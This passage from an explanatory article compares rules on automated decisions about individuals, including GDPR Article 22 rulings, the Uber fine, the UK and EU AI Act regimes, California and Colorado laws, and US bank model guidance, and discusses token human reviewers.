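
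Cancelling a contract or denying a state benefit has a legal effect, and refusing a loan usually affects someone in a similarly significant way. Refusing the $1,400 kitchen claim probably counts too, because the customer may be entitled to that money under the policy. It makes no difference whether the software is AI. As the digital advertising trade publication PPC Land points out, the test is whether the output has a consequence for a person. If Michigan were in the EU, Article 22 could have covered MiDAS even though it used fixed rules rather than a trained model.

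A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Other articles require the company to tell people about these decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

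Most businesses would probably prefer to rely on the contract exception, which applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. In guidelines revised in 2018, EU regulators accept that routine human involvement can be impractical when there are very many cases, but the company has to show that no less intrusive method would work. The insurer could argue that human review is impractical for all 10,000 daily claims, but it would struggle to argue this for the 150 automatic refusals, which about three people could read in a day.

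### When a score is already the decision

Companies often divide a decision between them, with one calculating a score and another acting on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender made the decision.

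The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, neither company could be made to explain it. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation because it would not have made the decision.

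The ruling matters to any business that buys scores. If the insurer buys fraud scores from a vendor and its handlers refuse nearly every claim the vendor rates as risky, the vendor may be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though an employee of the insurer signs each letter. The court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow a score before the business counts as drawing strongly on it.

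In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the ruling as a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions. A company must describe, in a form the person can understand, how it used their data to reach the result. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the outcome, but sending a complicated formula is not. A company that considers the details a trade secret must give them to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

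An explanation of this kind could have helped the customers whom the insurer wrongly refused after its invoice software began to include sales tax. The refusal letter might have stated that the software read the plumber's invoice as $1,512 and that the insurer would have paid if the figure had been $1,400. The customer could then have checked the invoice and seen that the difference was the tax. A score of 0.66 alone would not have revealed the fault.

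### Uber's automatic deactivations

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), imposed on Uber over drivers who lost access to its app. The decision is dated August 17, 2026, and the AP announced it four days later. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 over data transfers.

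CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French privacy regulator, says the case began in France in 2020, when a human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The group added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 for other breaches.

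Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. It temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected signs of fraud, for example if a driver seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare or to have accepted trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, a permanent one.

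The AP reasoned that these decisions met both conditions of Article 22 because no person took part in them and they had a significant effect, since a deactivated driver could not earn money through Uber. It also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are so serious. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations.

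Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It said that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which the AP disputes. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told another outlet it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that it never did. But both statements are journalists' paraphrases, and a court will have to settle the facts.

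Even if Uber wins on permanent deactivations, it will still have to defend the temporary ones. That part of the appeal may depend on whether losing a few days' income affects a driver significantly enough. Uber argues that few people were affected, since only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total.

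The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion; the legal maximum is 4 percent. Uber may never pay that amount. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still contesting, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would remove the insurer's difficulty with its 150 refusals. It might have helped Uber too, but Uber would still have had to meet one of the conditions and inform its drivers.

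### Britain's more permissive rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on February 5, 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

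A British insurer can therefore refuse the kitchen claim automatically without showing that automation is necessary. It must tell the customer about the decision, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention if they ask. The law is stricter when a significant decision uses sensitive data. A travel insurer that uses medical records to refuse claims, for example, would generally need the customer's explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest.

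The safeguards resemble those in the EU, but the difference matters because most people never appeal. Of the hypothetical insurer's 150 automatic refusals a day, 40 are wrong. If a person reads all 150 before the letters go out and catches 70 percent of the errors, 12 wrong refusals a day remain. If the insurer relies on appeals instead, and 5 percent of refused customers appeal and every justified appeal succeeds, 38 remain.

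PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch authority did not know about their right to human intervention. Refusal letters therefore need to prominently state the right to challenge the decision.

British companies have also had to plan without final guidance on the new articles, which are binding regardless. The ICO published its interpretation as a draft on March 31, 2026, and the consultation closed on May 29, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The guidance was still a draft in June. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the regulator will withdraw the previous version once the new one is final.

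### Continuing duties under the EU AI Act

Article 22 concerns individual decisions, while the EU's AI Act mostly regulates the systems used to make them. The Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which it lists by purpose. Some of these duties fall on the provider, the company that supplies the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work.

A high-risk system must automatically log events while it runs. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Disputes can last longer than that. The doctor who challenged Cigna over his vitamin D test needed seven months to win. A company that expects appeals should keep its records longer than the minimum.

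The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most uses, the Act does not require a person to approve every decision, and a human on the loop can satisfy it. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

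After launch, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The provider has a wider duty, called post-market monitoring, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or say how many decisions to audit, so a company could collect a lot of data and still not know how often the system is wrong.

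EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems. Until then, a European company can put a high-risk system into service without meeting them, although Article 22 already applies.

Much routine business automation will remain outside these requirements even after that date. The high-risk list includes recruitment, managing workers, assessing people's credit, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. It doesn't include home insurance claims, so the insurer's claims model would not be high-risk. Software that sorts customer messages by subject, forecasts bread sales or estimates house prices would not be either. The list covers allocating work to employees based on their behaviour or personal traits, but not forecasting how many staff a call centre needs.

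The list would probably cover a system that deactivates drivers, because it includes evaluating workers and ending their contracts. The system must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which a simple rule that removes anyone below a fixed rating might not. A separate EU directive on platform work requires a person to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, whether or not the system meets that definition. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

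### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but two states will start to apply their own rules on January 1, 2027. California's regulations, issued under its existing privacy law, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

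White & Case's *CPPA Finalizes Rules* lists significant decisions as those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Insurance is not on the list. The rules also exempt many smaller businesses. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they cover a company only if it has annual revenue of about $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

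A covered business must tell people about the technology before or when it collects the data it plans to use. The notice has to explain the system's purpose, how its output affects the decision, what part people play, and what happens to someone who opts out. The business must then either let people opt out and have the decision made another way, or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn it. There are exceptions for some hiring, admissions and work assignment systems if they don't discriminate unlawfully. Businesses must also assess the risks of using the technology for significant decisions.

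Colorado took a different approach in May 2026, when it replaced a broader AI law that had never taken effect with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person makes the final choice. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring someone. The act covers the areas on California's list, as well as insurance and essential public services.

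A deployer must post a notice that it uses such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". At the 5 percent appeal rate, the insurer's 150 daily refusals would lead to about eight such reviews a day, which would cost $45. It would be hard to call that commercially unreasonable, though a company with thinner margins and longer files might argue that its own reviews are.

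Deployers must also keep records, which can include version numbers and change logs, for at least three years. Developers, the companies that supply the technology, must tell their customers within a reasonable time about updates likely to affect the system's output. An insurer that rents its model would therefore have a legal right to learn that the vendor had replaced it, though not necessarily beforehand.

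The new Colorado act has wide exclusions. It exempts fraud prevention, and it also exempts administrative routing, customer service triage and workflow management when they don't materially influence someone's access to a service. A system like MiDAS could arguably fall under the fraud exemption. The act treats insurers already subject to a separate state law on algorithms and consumer data as compliant in their insurance business, so a Denver customer of the insurer might gain little from it.

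The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives an example in which a claims administrator hired by an insurer refuses a home insurance claim based solely on software. The sample letter tells the customer this and gives two reasons for the refusal: the customer's previous claims and an inference about future claims based on location. The draft rejects vague reasons such as "internal standards".

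Colorado's attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, but was still holding a hearing on an interim draft on October 26. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) also notes that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the act. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review requirements, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins.

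### Guidance for American banks

American bank regulators asked for continuing checks on models long before these laws. On April 17, 2026, they replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes three main kinds of check. Validation tests whether a model is sound, generally before its first use. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model's performance declines as customers, products or markets change.

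The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism of the model by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. Under the guidance, banks should monitor models they buy as well as those they build. They are not expected to have a person review individual decisions, and the guidance gives customers no right to an explanation.

The bank guidance covers some systems that rules about individual decisions miss. A forecast of house prices or staffing needs is not a decision about a particular person, so nobody can appeal against it, but a bank following the guidance would still compare the forecast with the result. If Zillow had done the same for the homes it bought, it might have found sooner that it was paying too much.

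The guidance is detailed but sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, as well as generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* says they plan to ask for information about those systems. For now, if a bank replaces a conventional scoring model with a language model, the guidance no longer applies to that system, even though the language model is probably harder to monitor.

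### Prior review, notice, appeal and monitoring

| Rules | What triggers them | Person involved before the decision | Notice or explanation | Human review on request | Continuing monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, including the logic | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Not specified |
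| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Only for some uses of sensitive data | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Use on the high-risk list | Rarely, but someone must be able to step in | Yes | No general right | Yes, by provider and deployer |
| California, from January 2027 | Listed decision without human involvement | No, but people can often opt out | Before use | Yes, if there is no opt-out | Risk assessments |
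| Colorado, from January 2027 | Output that materially influences a listed decision | No | Before use, and within 30 days of a bad outcome | Where commercially reasonable | No general duty, but records for three years |
| US bank guidance | Significant statistical models | No | No | No | Yes, but not enforceable |

Provisions on monitoring appear mainly in rules that give individuals fewer rights. This leaves a gap when one fault affects many people. Suppose a customer appeals under Article 22 and a handler finds that the software wrongly added sales tax to the invoice. Article 22 entitles that customer to a new decision, but it doesn't expressly require the insurer to look for the other 1,839 people with the same problem. Monitoring might have revealed the fault earlier, but the AI Act's duty to monitor doesn't cover home insurance claims.

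Errors that benefit customers, such as the slow-leak payments, get even less attention, because no customer would use these rights to report them. Apart from the bank guidance, which doesn't apply to insurers, these rules leave it to the company to look for such losses out of self-interest.

### Do these rules encourage token reviewers?

If strict rules apply only when no person takes part, a company can try to escape them by adding a person who does very little. Reading the insurer's 150 daily refusals properly takes 25 hours and costs $900. An employee who spends ten seconds on each can sign them all in 25 minutes, for $15. If that signature counted as human involvement, the insurer would no longer need an exception under Article 22, and its customers would lose the right to contest the decision under that article, leaving them worse off than if the insurer had openly automated the refusals.

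Regulators do not count a signature alone as human involvement. Under the 2018 EU guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority took the same position in a 2025 draft, adding that reviewers must use their authority when a case requires it. British law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it.

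The American definitions are more specific. In California, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, someone who reconsiders a decision must be trained, look at the available relevant primary evidence, know the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". If Cigna's doctors did sign refusals after an average of 1.2 seconds without reading the files, which Cigna disputes, their work would fail all of these tests. The work of the Polish job advisers whose managers forbade them to override the algorithm would also fail them.

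This works well against deliberate evasion, provided that someone checks. A regulator can't tell from a refusal letter whether the reviewer spent ten minutes or ten seconds on the case, and usually has to wait for a complaint. In the Uber case, the AP found no human involvement at all, and the decision still came six years after the drivers' group complained. A company with a reviewer on every file would be harder to investigate. Records of review times and overrides would help, and regulators could reasonably demand them from any company that says its decisions are not automated.

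Honest but ineffective review is a harder problem. Suppose the insurer's reviewers are trained, have full authority and spend ten minutes on each file, but catch only 30 percent of the errors. Their review would probably pass every legal test, because the tests cover how a reviewer should work and don't set a minimum catch rate. The decisions would then fall outside Article 22, even though most of the wrong ones would go uncorrected. The research described above suggests that catch rates this low are possible.

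Colorado's approach largely avoids this, because adding a reviewer doesn't by itself remove the company's duties. If the output still influences the decision, the customer gets an explanation and can ask for another review. But businesses object that they gain too little from reviewing decisions properly. Crenshaw (2026) makes this case for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Under the October draft, the state would presume that an output influenced a decision if the reviewer looked at the output and the decision was consistent with it. The presumption would apply even if a careful reviewer had reached the same conclusion independently.

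The insurer's figures support part of that complaint. The model is right about 692 of the 800 claims in the daily review queue, so even perfect reviewers would agree with it 86.5 percent of the time, and agreement is poor evidence that they merely copied it. But the draft lets a company rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. This would be much harder to prove if reviewers saw the model's answer first than if they wrote down their own judgement beforehand, as suggested earlier for measuring automation bias, which would give the insurer that evidence for every claim.

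Two of Crenshaw's other arguments are weaker. He says the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override, but the signed act also requires that person to consider the evidence and not default to the output. He also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria, since they have no discretion. But MiDAS and Robodebt both used fixed rules and simple arithmetic, and the people they wrongly accused needed human review at least as much as anyone refused by a trained model.
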